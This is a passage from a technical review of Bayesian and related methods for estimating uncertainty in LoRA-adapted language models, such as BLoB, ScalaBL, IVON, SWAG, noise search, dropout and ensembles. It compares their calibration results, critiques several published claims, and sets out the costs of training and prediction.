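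The advantage disappeared on harder, less familiar questions. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and tested on college physics. BLoB's NLL was 1.46, better than ordinary fine-tuning (1.66) but worse than guessing uniformly among four answers (1.39). Laplace scored 1.36.

### Fewer random numbers

BLoB gives a 7-billion-weight model well over a million random weights. ScalaBL, from the SRI group that later built the Bayesian Adaptation Gym, has a few hundred. Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, put a random vector s between the two matrices of the adapter:

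W = W₀ + B diag(s) A

An adapter of rank r is a sum of r components, each a column of B times a row of A. The entry sⱼ sets the strength of component j. ScalaBL learns a mean and standard deviation for each sⱼ and keeps A and B as point estimates. At rank 8, this adds eight means and eight standard deviations, or 16 parameters, for each adapted matrix. Qwen2.5-7B has 57 adapted matrices, so ScalaBL adds 912 parameters, while BLoB adds 1.6 million. For the 32-billion-weight version, ScalaBL adds 2,064 and BLoB adds 5.3 million.

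However, a draw can only strengthen or weaken a change that the adapter has learned, not replace it with a different one. If the training data leave it unclear which features of a question matter, ScalaBL has no direct way to represent that uncertainty.

The restriction worsened results only slightly on the smaller model. The table gives the ECE in percent, followed by the NLL. The ensemble averages three adapters from separate training runs.

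| Model and task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Ensemble | BLoB | ScalaBL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Winogrande-small | 20.1 / 1.94 | 19.1 / 1.33 | 7.9 / 0.51 | 8.9 / 0.51 |
| 7B, ARC-Challenge | 10.1 / 1.05 | 10.1 / 0.75 | 4.0 / 0.30 | 5.0 / 0.31 |
| 7B, OpenBookQA | 6.4 / 0.38 | 5.0 / 0.27 | 2.2 / 0.21 | 2.4 / 0.23 |
| 32B, Winogrande-small | 12.9 / 1.08 | 11.2 / 0.67 | 7.5 / 0.44 | 10.9 / 0.65 |
| 32B, ARC-Challenge | 5.9 / 0.49 | 4.9 / 0.30 | 5.1 / 0.40 | 5.0 / 0.32 |
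| 32B, OpenBookQA | 2.2 / 0.13 | 1.9 / 0.11 | 2.5 / 0.12 | 2.3 / 0.12 |

Across all six tasks with the 7-billion-weight model, ScalaBL's NLL was never more than 0.02 above BLoB's, even though ScalaBL used 456 random numbers and BLoB used 1.6 million. This suggests that, for these tasks, a suitable overall amount of noise matters more than modelling in detail which weights are uncertain. Samplawski and colleagues also left out flipout because it made no noticeable difference.

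The case for any distribution over adapter weights is weaker on the larger model. Ordinary fine-tuning was already well calibrated on the easier tasks, and the ensemble had the lowest NLL on four of the six tasks. The exception is Winogrande-small, where BLoB was clearly best and ScalaBL was barely better than the ensemble, though both variational methods lost more than 1.5 points of accuracy. The comparison omits the Laplace approximation because it ran out of memory on an 80 GB processor.

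DALorRA (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026, *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*) places its randomness in the same position, but it multiplies each rank component by a random 0 or 1 and learns the probability of a 1. A binary choice has no gradient, so training replaces it with a continuous value between 0 and 1. The method adds one parameter per component, or 520 in total for Llama-3.1-8B. On ARC-Challenge, it cut the ECE from 16.4% to 5.6% with about the same accuracy.

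BLoB had 5.9% in the same test, a difference well within the variation between runs. A comparison with switching off a fixed number of components at random is more informative. Random switching did worse than learned probabilities, and the best number of components to switch off depended on the task. On Winogrande-medium and OpenBookQA, the settings that gave the best calibration severely reduced accuracy. Zhang and colleagues did not compare DALorRA with ScalaBL, so it is unclear whether switches are better than continuous strengths.

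### Getting the variances from the optimizer

BLoB and ScalaBL train the standard deviations as extra parameters. IVON, a variational optimizer, gets them from a quantity that it needs anyway. AdamW, the usual optimizer for fine-tuning, keeps a running estimate for each weight that sets the size of its steps. IVON keeps an estimate h of the curvature in the same place, and computes the variance of the weight from it:

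v = 1 / (N′(h + δ))

Here δ is the weight decay and N′ is an effective number of training examples. Multiplying out the bracket gives 1/(N′δ + N′h), which is 1/(λ + Nh) with N′ in place of N and a prior precision λ of N′δ. Setting N′ above the real number of examples makes the posterior colder.

At each step, IVON draws an adapter from the current Gaussian and computes the gradient there. It uses the gradient to update the mean in the ordinary way. It also multiplies the gradient by the draw's offset from the mean and divides by the variance, which gives a noisy estimate of the curvature. This works because the loss curves upward if the slope tends to be positive when the draw is above the mean and negative when it is below. Averaging the curvature estimates over many steps gives h.

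In *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025) used IVON to fine-tune adapters, treating both A and B as random. After training, they pruned each matrix by setting the 10% of its weights with the highest variance to zero. These weights matter least to the training loss, but sampling them still adds noise to the predictions. Pruning a small fraction of weights this way noticeably improved calibration, left accuracy the same or slightly higher, and worked better than removing weights at random.

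These are their averages over the six multiple-choice tasks with Llama-3.2-3B:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 79.5 | 18.7 | 1.74 |
| Laplace, KFAC | 79.2 | 8.2 | 0.55 |
| Laplace, diagonal | 76.4 | 19.9 | 0.69 |
| BLoB, mean only | 80.1 | 10.9 | 0.65 |
| BLoB, ten draws | 78.4 | 5.4 | 0.52 |
| IVON-LoRA, mean only | 80.8 | 13.3 | 0.80 |
| IVON-LoRA, ten draws | 80.7 | 10.1 | 0.65 |

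IVON-LoRA was the most accurate method. Cong and colleagues describe its calibration as comparable to that of the other Bayesian methods, but its ECE was nearly twice BLoB's, and Laplace with KFAC also did better on both calibration measures. On Winogrande-small, IVON-LoRA answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, but its NLL was 1.04, worse than the 0.693 it would get by giving each answer a probability of 50%. It is a good replacement for AdamW when accuracy matters most, since it takes few code changes and adds less than 1% to the time of a training step, but BLoB gave better probabilities in this test.

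### More flexible distributions

All the Gaussians so far treat the random weights as independent. Bayesian-LoRA, which Lin and colleagues introduced, relaxes this with an idea from sparse Gaussian processes, where a few well-chosen variables control many others. Each of A and B gets a small random matrix U, 9 × 9 in the main experiments. Two learned matrices expand it to the full size of the factor:

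A = T_r U T_c + noise

One random entry of U therefore shifts many adapter weights together. A normalizing flow, which is a learned, invertible transformation, also reshapes the distribution over U, so it need not be Gaussian. On OpenBookQA, adding the flow raised accuracy from 79.0% to 81.6% and lowered the NLL from 0.58 to 0.49. The whole method adds 0.42 million parameters to an adapter of 4.48 million and takes about 1.2 times as long to train as ordinary LoRA.

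On Winogrande-small with Llama-2-7B, Bayesian-LoRA cut the ECE from 30.8% to 4.9% and raised accuracy from 68.0% to 70.9%. But its NLL was 0.79, compared with 0.63 for BLoB, so it must have been very confident in some wrong answers. Across the six tasks, it had the highest accuracy on five and the lowest NLL on four, but its NLL on those four was only 0.01 or 0.02 lower than BLoB's.

Even that margin is hard to interpret. The BLoB figures are identical to those in the BLoB paper, which reports training for a fixed 5,000 steps without a validation set. Lin and colleagues stopped training at the lowest validation NLL and used label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less than full confidence in the right answer. Early stopping and label smoothing can both improve calibration without any distribution over weights.

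In *BaLoRA* (Coscia, Löwe and Welling, 2026), the amount of noise depends on the question. Each entry of A has a standard deviation proportional to its size, and a small network computes the ratio from the layer's input. Since B is fixed, the noise can be added after A has compressed the input to r numbers, so each token needs only r random draws per adapter.

The reported benefit of BaLoRA for language models is accuracy. Llama-3-8B averaged 84.7% over eight commonsense tasks with BaLoRA, up from 80.8% with LoRA. Coscia and colleagues present this as a comparison under identical settings, but in another table they take the same LoRA scores from an earlier paper. They measured calibration only on image classification, so there is no evidence yet that BaLoRA calibrates a language model. Even on images the gains were small. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the ECE fell from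 4.25% to 4.12%.

Its prior is also unusual. The prior variance of each weight is proportional to the square of that weight's learned mean, and the means cancel out of the divergence. The penalty therefore controls the amount of noise but doesn't pull the means towards zero, as an ordinary Gaussian prior would. (The printed formula for the divergence has 1 + p where the stated prior implies 1 − p, p being a dropout rate, which matters to anyone writing their own code.)

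### What changes compared with Laplace

A variational method adds random noise to the weights during training, so their means adapt to give good answers even when perturbed. A Laplace approximation instead centers its Gaussian on weights trained without that noise. The results for strong models fit this explanation. On ARC-Challenge with Qwen2.5-7B, Samplawski and colleagues found an ECE of 37.9% for Laplace and 4.0% for BLoB, a variational method.

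Adaptation may also explain why ignoring correlations between weights does less damage here than in a Laplace approximation. A network that trains with independent noise can reach weights where such noise does little harm. Cong and colleagues found that the diagonal Laplace approximation was less accurate than AdamW and no better calibrated, while BLoB, which is also diagonal, had the lowest NLL of all. Adaptation helps with familiar questions, but the spread may still be too narrow in the directions that unfamiliar questions depend on.

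A variational method needs a new training run for each choice of prior, whereas a Laplace approximation can use an existing trained adapter, as long as the training data are available, and its λ can be changed afterwards. Variational training can also raise or lower accuracy. With Llama-3.2-3B, BLoB with ten draws gained 1.2 points on ARC-Challenge and lost 4.6 on Winogrande-medium. However, variational prediction takes only ordinary forward passes with sampled weights. Linearized prediction needs derivatives, which are manageable for four answer options but can take too much memory for a whole vocabulary.

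It is also unclear whether the distribution produces the gains. BLoB's means alone, which are a point estimate, account for 74% to 89% of its reduction in NLL on every Llama-2-7B task except BoolQ, where there was almost nothing to gain. They account for a smaller share of the reduction in ECE, between 39% and 53%. On average for Llama-3.2-3B, the mean alone gives 89% of the NLL reduction for BLoB and 86% for IVON-LoRA.

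Much of the benefit therefore looks like regularization, with noise and the penalty on large weights keeping the adapter from overfitting. The baselines had little such protection. Wang and colleagues tested a weight decay of only 0.00001, and training for 5,000 steps repeats the smallest datasets many times.

When training instead ran for five passes over each dataset, the NLL of ordinary fine-tuning on Winogrande-small, the smallest set, fell from 3.17 to 0.82, while BLoB's was 0.65. Stopping earlier thus removed most of BLoB's advantage in NLL on that set, though BLoB still had about half the ECE, 10.4% against 19.6%. On BoolQ, the largest set, five passes meant more training than before, and the NLL of ordinary fine-tuning rose from 0.32 to 0.67 while BLoB's stayed at 0.31.

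## Getting weight samples more simply: noise search, weight averaging, dropout and ensembles

Since ScalaBL did nearly as well as BLoB with only a few hundred random numbers, even simpler ways of drawing weights may be enough. Several methods skip both the curvature calculation and the variational objective, and instead add noise to a finished adapter, reuse weights from the training run, randomly switch off inputs, or train the adapter several times.

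### Adding noise to a finished adapter

Training-Free Bayesianization starts from an adapter that someone has already trained, and adds as much noise as it can without changing the loss by more than a set tolerance. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, make only A random, as BLoB does. The steps are:

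1. Compute the singular value decomposition of B, which writes it as U diag(d) Vᵀ. The r columns of U are directions of length one at right angles to each other, V is a rotation, and the singular values d₁ to dᵣ give the strength of each direction.
2. Replace B with U diag(d) and A with VᵀA. Their product doesn't change.
3. Add independent Gaussian noise to the new A, with a standard deviation of σ_q/dᵢ for every entry in row i.
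4. Measure the loss on an "anchor" dataset. If it has changed by less than the tolerance, try a larger σ_q, and otherwise a smaller one. Each round halves the remaining range.

Suppose the singular values are 4 and 1 and σ_q is 0.02. The first row of A gets a spread of 0.005 and the second a spread of 0.02. Multiplying by B scales the first row by 4 and the second by 1, so both contribute noise of 0.02 to the full weight matrix. Without the division by dᵢ, the noise would depend on how training split the change between B and A. Doubling B and halving A leaves BA the same, but would double the effect of constant noise on A.

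Shi and colleagues used one σ_q for all layers and searched for its value between 0.001 and 0.015 in five rounds. Their anchor set was 500 training questions labelled with the adapter's own answers, and the tolerance was 0.3% of the starting NLL. Anchor sets of 100 to 2,000 questions gave similar results. The table shows the NLL for Llama-3.1-8B after five passes over each training set, with ten draws for the methods that sample.

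| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Ordinary + noise search | Ensemble of three | BLoB | BLoB means + noise search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.20 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Winogrande-medium | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
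| BoolQ | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

On an ordinary adapter, the noise search did about as well as an ensemble of three, which needs three training runs. It was well behind BLoB, and on ARC-Challenge it only reduced the ECE from 16.4% to 11.6%. The best results came from starting with BLoB's means, but this requires training with BLoB first, so it isn't training-free. Replacing the standard deviations that BLoB learned for about two million weights with a single searched number changed the NLL by at most 0.03 on every task.

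Dividing by dᵢ also mattered less than one would expect from the derivation. When Shi and colleagues gave every entry of A the same spread, the NLL was again within 0.03 on all six tasks, although accuracy was 1.5 to 2 points lower on the two Winogrande sets.

The search worked best on an adapter that was already fairly well calibrated. Shi and colleagues trained this adapter on all six tasks together, about 20,000 questions in total. The noise cut its ECE from 4.7% to 1.1% and its NLL from 0.35 to 0.34, while accuracy fell from 86.7% to 86.5%. Applying the noise to the last layer alone also gave an ECE of 1.1%.

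### How the tolerance sets the uncertainty

Shi and colleagues describe the search as a form of variational inference. They prove that for any weight β on the KL term there is some limit on the loss at which the search finds the same σ_q as the variational objective. The theorem has three conditions:

- The loss is the NLL, and it is convex in σ_q over a range that starts at zero.
- The approximate posterior is the Gaussian described above, with equal spread in each of the directions that B can reach.
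- The prior is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with a standard deviation larger than that range.

The last condition is odd, because a prior centred on the trained weights already depends on the training data. The KL term then penalizes only the posterior's spread, as in BaLoRA.

The bigger gap is that the theorem doesn't say which limit to use. Near the trained weights, the loss rises roughly as cσ_q²/2, where c is its curvature in σ_q. If the tolerance allows a rise of ε, the search returns

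σ_q = √(2ε/c)

Quadrupling the tolerance therefore doubles the spread, with the same adapter and the same data. For comparison, the variational objective with K random weights, N training questions and a wide prior has its optimum where the loss has risen by

ε = βK / (2N)

Llama-3.1-8B has about 2.1 million random weights in this setup, and Winogrande-small has 640 questions. With β = 1, which is Bayes' rule, the formula would allow the NLL to rise by about 1,700 nats per question. The quadratic approximation fails long before that, but the paper's tolerance, 0.3% of the starting NLL, is clearly far smaller. On a two-choice question, the adapter gives its own answer a probability of at least 0.5, so the starting NLL is at most 0.693 nats and the tolerance is at most 0.0021 nats. That corresponds to a β of about one millionth. The procedure is variational inference only in the sense that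 every tolerance corresponds to some β.

A fixed tolerance also removes most of the effect of dataset size. Winogrande-medium has four times as many questions as Winogrande-small, which should roughly halve the posterior's spread in the directions that the data determine well. For the ordinary adapter, the search gave a σ_q of 0.0045 on the small set and 0.0044 on the medium one. For BLoB's means, σ_q rose from 0.0058 to 0.0063.

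The labels are the adapter's own answers, so the tolerance limits how much confidence the noise may remove on familiar questions. Shi and colleagues note that an overfitted adapter can take a larger tolerance, and the remaining ECE of 11.6% on ARC-Challenge suggests that 0.3% was too strict there. Anyone with labelled held-out questions could use them to tune the tolerance, but could also fit a temperature on them instead.

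### Averaging weights along the training path

Fine-tuning uses random batches, so at a constant learning rate the weights never quite settle and keep moving around a region of low loss. Stochastic weight averaging records them at intervals, usually once per pass over the data, and uses their mean. SWAG extends this by fitting a Gaussian to the recorded weights. Onal, Flöge and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, applied it to LoRA adapters. For T recorded sets of weights wₜ, the mean and covariance are

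w̄ = (1/T) Σₜ wₜ

Σ = ½ [ diag( (1/T) Σₜ wₜ² − w̄² ) + DDᵀ/(k − 1) ]

The columns of D are the last k deviations from the mean. The first term in the brackets holds a variance for each weight, and the second records which weights moved together. For example, suppose two weights have recorded values of (0.8, 1.2), (1.0, 1.0) and (1.2, 0.8), so the mean is (1, 1). The first term gives each weight a variance of 0.027, and the second gives each a variance of 0.04 and the pair a covariance of −0.04. Halving the sum gives a variance of 0.033 and a covariance of −0.02. In draws from this Gaussian, one weight still tends to be higher when the other is lower, but their correlation is −0.6, compared with −1 in the recorded values.

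Onal and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with 15 draws. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, then NLL.

| Method | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 77.9 / 0.68 | 76.2 / 0.69 | 78.3 / 0.68 | 57.8 / 1.14 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 77.7 / 0.68 | 75.8 / 0.69 | 77.8 / 0.68 | 55.4 / 1.20 |
| Ensemble of five | 78.0 / 0.68 | 76.8 / 0.65 | 77.5 / 0.67 | 57.6 / 1.08 |
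| Mean of the recorded weights | 81.2 / 1.00 | 77.0 / 0.89 | 82.7 / 1.06 | 63.5 / 1.87 |
| SWAG | 81.9 / 0.60 | 77.0 / 0.79 | 80.9 / 0.62 | 62.3 / 1.12 |
| Five SWAG runs | 82.8 / 0.49 | 79.2 / 0.59 | 83.7 / 0.53 | 66.5 / 0.91 |

Using the mean alone raised accuracy on every task but made the NLL much worse. Sampling around the mean lowered the NLL again, to slightly below that of ordinary fine-tuning on three tasks but above it on CommonsenseQA. Combining five SWAG runs gave the lowest NLL on all four tasks. Onal and colleagues consider this five-run version competitive with Laplace-LoRA, which had an NLL of 0.65 on OpenBookQA, 0.49 on ARC-Easy and 0.88 on ARC-Challenge. However, they took those figures from Yang and colleagues, who trained different adapters.

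The width of a SWAG posterior depends on the optimizer as well as the data. A higher learning rate makes the weights move more, which widens the Gaussian even with the same training set. After trying many schedules, Onal and colleagues set the rate to half the maximum used in fine-tuning. They also note that a scale factor on the noise lets the user trade accuracy against calibration. This factor plays the same role as the tolerance in the noise search.

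### Shrinking the random part to a small matrix

SWAG stores a mean, a variance and k deviations for every weight, or k + 2 numbers. For RoBERTa-large with rank-8 adapters and k = 10, this turns 0.8 million adapter weights into 9.4 million stored numbers. B-LoRA-XS, which Marszałek, Bałazy and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal Ranks, Maximum Confidence*, introduced, applies SWAG to far fewer weights. It computes the singular value decomposition of the pretrained matrix W₀, takes the r strongest directions on each side as fixed matrices B and A, and trains only an r × r matrix R between them:

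W = W₀ + BRA

At rank 8, R has 64 weights per adapted matrix, so the same model needs only 74,000 stored numbers. At rank 25 it needs 0.7 million, which is still less than an ordinary rank-8 adapter without any distribution. (The printed covariance formula leaves out the division by k − 1, which with k = 10 would make the second term nine times too large.)

On four text-classification tasks, B-LoRA-XS had a lower ECE and NLL than ordinary LoRA, and did at least as well as SWAG on full adapters with 5 to 15 times fewer numbers. It needed very little information about correlations, since it was about as well calibrated with k = 2 as with larger values. Calibration became much worse only when Marszałek and colleagues dropped the correlations entirely. When they cut the training data, B-LoRA-XS lost accuracy about as fast as the other methods.

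The saving is small compared with the size of the model. At four bytes each, 9.4 million numbers take 38 MB, while RoBERTa-large takes about 1.4 GB. The saving would matter mostly to someone who stores many adapters for one model.

The choice of directions is important. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces*, Dubovik, Marszałek and colleagues (2026) fitted a Laplace approximation to R with each of four sets of directions: those from W₀, cosine waves, random directions, and those from a version of the decomposition that also accounts for the layer's typical inputs. Both versions of the decomposition generally gave the best accuracy and NLL, and random directions did much worse, especially at rank 8. Modelling correlations with KFAC helped a little but didn't make up for badly chosen directions. The gap in accuracy and NLL also appeared on Llama-2-7B, but ECE showed no clear pattern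 there.

Their test on unfamiliar inputs is less encouraging. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large to judge whether sentences are grammatical, then used the entropy of its predictions to detect text from two other tasks:

| Method | AUROC, paraphrase pairs | AUROC, film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| SWAG on the full adapter | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Small matrix R, point estimate | 0.70 | 0.84 |
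| Small matrix R, SWAG (B-LoRA-XS) | 0.73 | 0.74 |

SWAG on the full adapter was slightly worse than chance at telling unfamiliar text from familiar text. Its average entropy on the unfamiliar text was high, at 0.36 and 0.43 against 0.02 and 0.05 for ordinary LoRA, so it must have been at least as uncertain about familiar sentences. A point estimate of R did about as well as B-LoRA-XS on one task and clearly better on the other. Mutual information reached only 0.58 and 0.64 with B-LoRA-XS. Dubovik and colleagues therefore found little benefit from a distribution over weights for detecting unfamiliar text.

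### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout sets a random fraction of a layer's inputs to zero at each training step and scales up the rest to compensate. Practitioners usually switch it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and averages the predictions from several passes. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed interpreting this as approximate variational inference, with q as the distribution over weights that the random zeros produce.

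Zeroing an input to a LoRA adapter has the same effect as zeroing a column of its matrix A. At a dropout rate of p, each weight in A is zero with probability p and otherwise 1/(1 − p) times its trained value. Its standard deviation is √(p/(1 − p)) times the size of its trained value, or a third of that size at the usual rate of 0.1. The user sets this ratio before training, and the data doesn't change it. DALorRA avoids this problem by learning its probabilities.

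Dropout needs almost no extra code, but it has helped little in most tests. In the table from Onal and colleagues, its NLL matches that of ordinary fine-tuning on three tasks and is worse on ARC-Challenge. Shi and colleagues found small gains, for example from 0.88 to 0.83 on Winogrande-small. Dropout did better in the active-learning test by Samplawski and colleagues, where it performed about as well as BLoB.

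### Do ensembles approximate a posterior?

An adapter ensemble averages the predictions of several adapters trained with different random seeds. Samplawski and colleagues' claim that this in principle "samples weights from the true posterior" is hard to defend as a general statement. In the earlier example with one weight and eight successes in ten trials, every training run with the matching weight decay ends at w = 0.90, so an ensemble of any size would have no spread, but the posterior has a standard deviation of more than 0.5.

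Adapters have many separate regions of low loss, so their training runs end in different places. But the share of runs that reach a given region depends on the starting weights and the optimizer, and need not match the region's posterior probability. Each run also moves toward the lowest loss in its region, while posterior samples would be spread around that point.

The better defence of ensembles is that a few adapters from different regions might approximate the average prediction over plausible weights better than a Gaussian around one adapter would, even if none of them is a proper posterior draw. The SWAG results fit this view. Five SWAG runs, which cover several regions and also sample around each one, did better than either a single SWAG run or five ordinary adapters.

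Ensembles of ordinary adapters have a mixed record. In tests by Onal and colleagues, an ensemble of five barely changed the NLL. For detecting unfamiliar questions, it raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.94 when telling ARC-Easy from OpenBookQA, but lowered it from 0.89 to 0.86 for computer science questions. Samplawski and colleagues found that draws from BLoB, ScalaBL and the noise search often beat an ensemble of ten. Some comparisons put the ensemble at a disadvantage. Shi and colleagues, for example, averaged its members' logits instead of their probabilities, which hides some of the disagreement between members.

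How the members are trained matters more. *On the Construction and Implications of Low-Loss Valleys in LoRA-based Bayesian Inference* (Dold, Sommer and colleagues, 2026) used early stopping on held-out questions, a different learning-rate schedule and small perturbations of the weights during training. With Qwen2.5-7B on Winogrande-small, the NLL was 0.58 for a single ordinary adapter and 0.52 for an ensemble of three, down from 1.94 and 1.33 in the ScalaBL paper. BLoB, with its original settings, stayed at about 0.5. Most of BLoB's earlier lead over ensembles on this task therefore came from comparing it with overfitted adapters.

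### Averaging along paths between adapters

Dold and colleagues also studied the weights between separately trained adapters. They first followed a straight line from one adapter to another and found that the training loss rose in the middle. This doesn't prove that the two adapters are really different solutions, because the loss can also rise between adapters that make identical predictions. For example, flipping the sign of every weight in both B and A, like the rotations mentioned earlier, doesn't change the predictions. But halfway between an adapter and its flipped copy, every adapter weight is zero and the model is back to its pretrained state.

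Curved paths can go around such a barrier. The simplest one between adapters θ₀ and θ₂ has a single adjustable point θ₁:

θ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₀ + 2t(1 − t)θ₁ + t²θ₂

Each training step picks a random t between 0 and 1, builds the adapter θ(t), and adjusts θ₁ to lower that adapter's loss. Longer paths join several such curves end to end. These curves lowered the barriers but did not completely remove them. Training the end points along with the rest of the path gave smoother valleys on the training data, but less consistent gains on test questions.

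For prediction, the method averages the outputs of adapters at evenly spaced points along the path. These are the NLLs, with two adjustable points between each pair of trained adapters:

| Task | One adapter | BLoB | Ensemble of three | Ensemble of nine | Path through three | Path through five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small | 0.583 | 0.485 | 0.520 | 0.493 | 0.510 | 0.471 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.393 | 0.278 | 0.313 | 0.287 | 0.318 | 0.286 |
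| ARC-Easy | 0.131 | 0.095 | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.102 | 0.089 |
| Winogrande-medium | 0.432 | 0.377 | 0.384 | 0.373 | 0.385 | 0.371 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.258 | 0.201 | 0.225 | 0.218 | 0.225 | 0.220 |
| BoolQ | 0.273 | 0.225 | 0.259 | 0.253 | 0.251 | 0.258 |

A path through three adapters performed about as well as an ensemble of the same three. Besides the adapters, the path has four adjustable points, each as large as an adapter, so it stores seven sets of weights. It averages 13 predictions. The ensemble of nine stores only slightly more and had a lower NLL on five of the six tasks. The path through five adapters stores 13 sets and was better than the ensemble of nine on four tasks, mostly by less than the variation between runs. BLoB still had the lowest NLL on three tasks.

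The paths did produce more disagreement. Even the path through three adapters had higher mutual information than the ensemble of nine on every task. Dold and colleagues raised it further, without hurting the NLL, by penalizing similar predictions at distant points on the path during training. But mutual information that depends on the strength of a penalty is a poor measure of how much the data leave undetermined.

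Weighting the points equally also departs from Bayes' rule. For a fixed path with a uniform prior over positions, Bayes' rule would weight each point by the probability it gives to the training answers. If two points differed by 0.01 nats per question over 2,558 questions, one would get more than 100 billion times the weight of the other, and the average would consist almost entirely of a single adapter. Dold and colleagues tried these weights and found that equal ones predicted better. They argue that the path has already been fitted to the training data, so weighting by it again would count the data twice. That is a reasonable objection to the Bayesian weights, but equal weights still don't give a posterior.

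## What each method costs to fit and to run

Using a distribution over weights can lengthen training, add numbers to store, and increase the memory and time needed for each prediction. Training happens once, but the extra memory and time for prediction are needed for every question. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B by Shi and colleagues, BLoB added 33 seconds to a training run on Winogrande-small, while averaging over ten noisy adapters added 996 seconds to a single run through the test questions of six tasks.

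The table combines figures from several papers, so the comparison is rough. One pass means running the question through the model once. Stored numbers are for Qwen2.5-7B at rank 8, except for Laplace, and are in addition to an adapter with 3.8 million weights.

| Method | Extra training | Extra stored numbers | Memory to predict | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | None | None | Baseline | 1 pass |
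| Temperature scaling | One pass over held-out questions | 1 | Baseline | 1 pass |
| Laplace, KFAC | 2% to 14%, or about 1% if done once | About 5 million (Llama-2-7B) | Far above baseline | 1 forward pass and about 1 backward pass per option |
| BLoB | 8% to 21% | 1.6 million | Baseline | 10 passes |
| ScalaBL | One variational run | 912 | Baseline | 10 passes |
| Training-Free Bayesianization | A search of 7 to 15 minutes | 1 | Baseline | 10 passes |
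| Dropout | None | None | Baseline | 10 passes |
| Ensemble of ten | Nine more runs | 34 million | Baseline + 0.14 GB | 10 passes |

Storage is the smallest of the four costs. BLoB makes the adapter about 40% larger, but the extra 1.6 million numbers take only 6.5 MB, compared with 14 GB for the model's seven billion weights at two bytes each. In the ScalaBL paper, Samplawski and colleagues list Laplace as adding no parameters. Laplace trains no extra parameters, but its compressed curvature factors take up nearly as much space as the adapter.

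### Training time

Variational training needs one random number per random weight at each step, which is very little work compared with the billions of multiplications in the frozen model. When Cong and colleagues timed IVON on a consumer graphics card, the forward and backward passes took 167 milliseconds per step, drawing the weights took 1.0, and the optimizer's update took 0.5. In tests by Shi and colleagues, BLoB took 8% to 21% longer than ordinary fine-tuning and used at most 11% more memory.

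Other reports differ widely. Lin and colleagues measured 4.19 times the ordinary training time for Bayes by Backprop, compared with about 1.2 times for their own Bayesian-LoRA. Zhang and colleagues report that DALorRA trained in only 0.46 to 0.71 times the ordinary time, and attribute the speedup to its sparsity. Sparsity is unlikely to explain it, because the adapter does less than 1% of the model's arithmetic, so skipping part of it can't halve the total. These differences probably reflect the code and the training setup more than the methods.

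Training-Free Bayesianization needs no training beyond fine-tuning the adapter, but it does have to search for the right amount of noise. On Winogrande-small, the search took 1,203 seconds with four questions per batch, compared with 338 seconds for fine-tuning. The search stores no gradients, which leaves memory for larger batches, and with 12 questions per batch it took 446 seconds. On BoolQ, the largest dataset, it took 908 seconds, compared with 6,489 for fine-tuning.

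Shi and colleagues compare these search times with BLoB's full training time, but the search needs an adapter that has already been trained. Including the time to train one, the search takes 784 seconds on Winogrande-small, compared with 371 for BLoB, and BLoB is faster on five of the six tasks. The search therefore saves time mainly for someone who already has the adapter. However, Shi and colleagues note that BLoB's times exclude tuning its settings.

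Training an ensemble on one processor multiplies the training time by the number of members. A typical run in the Bayesian Adaptation Gym takes 5 to 20 minutes, so ten members would take 50 to 200 minutes. Training the members one after another needs no more memory than training one. Lin and colleagues say that ensembles need about three times the peak memory to train, which applies only if three members train at once.

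### Why Laplace needs little memory to fit and a lot to predict

Published figures for the Laplace approximation seem to contradict each other. Yang and colleagues found that it added 2% to 14% to the time and 1% to 4% to the memory needed to fine-tune Llama-2-7B on six tasks. On Winogrande-small, for example, the time rose from 8,287 to 8,442 seconds and the memory from 8.34 to 8.43 GB. But Samplawski and colleagues, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, found that Laplace needed far more memory than every other method they tested and that its memory use grew much faster with model size.

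Yang and colleagues' measurements are for fitting, and the benchmark's are for prediction. Fitting needs little memory because KFAC uses only two vectors per layer from each training question. For the matrix A at rank 8, the two vectors contain 4,104 numbers in total, while the gradient for A's weights contains 32,768.

Yang and colleagues computed the curvature ten times, once every 1,000 steps, and estimate that computing it once would add only about 1% to the time. In their timings, the ten computations added exactly 155 seconds on both Winogrande sets, although one has four times as many questions, and exactly 641 seconds on both ARC sets. One would expect passes over the whole training set to take longer on a larger set. *Calibrated Adaptation* (2026), which fits a Laplace approximation to adapters with orthogonal directions, reports that computing the curvature from roughly 1,000 examples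 takes about five minutes, also on Llama-2-7B.

Linearized prediction needs the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of the output scores with respect to the weights. With six million adapter weights and four bytes per derivative, J for a single position in a single text takes 24 MB for one score, 96 MB for four answer options, and 768 GB for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

Computing derivatives also takes more memory, because the backward pass needs intermediate results from every layer that an ordinary prediction can discard. Measurements by Shi and colleagues give an idea of the difference. With four questions per batch, their noise search, which runs only forward passes, needed 10.4 GB on Winogrande-small, while fine-tuning needed 12.9 GB. On BoolQ, which has longer texts, the search needed 16.3 GB and fine-tuning needed 29.5 GB.

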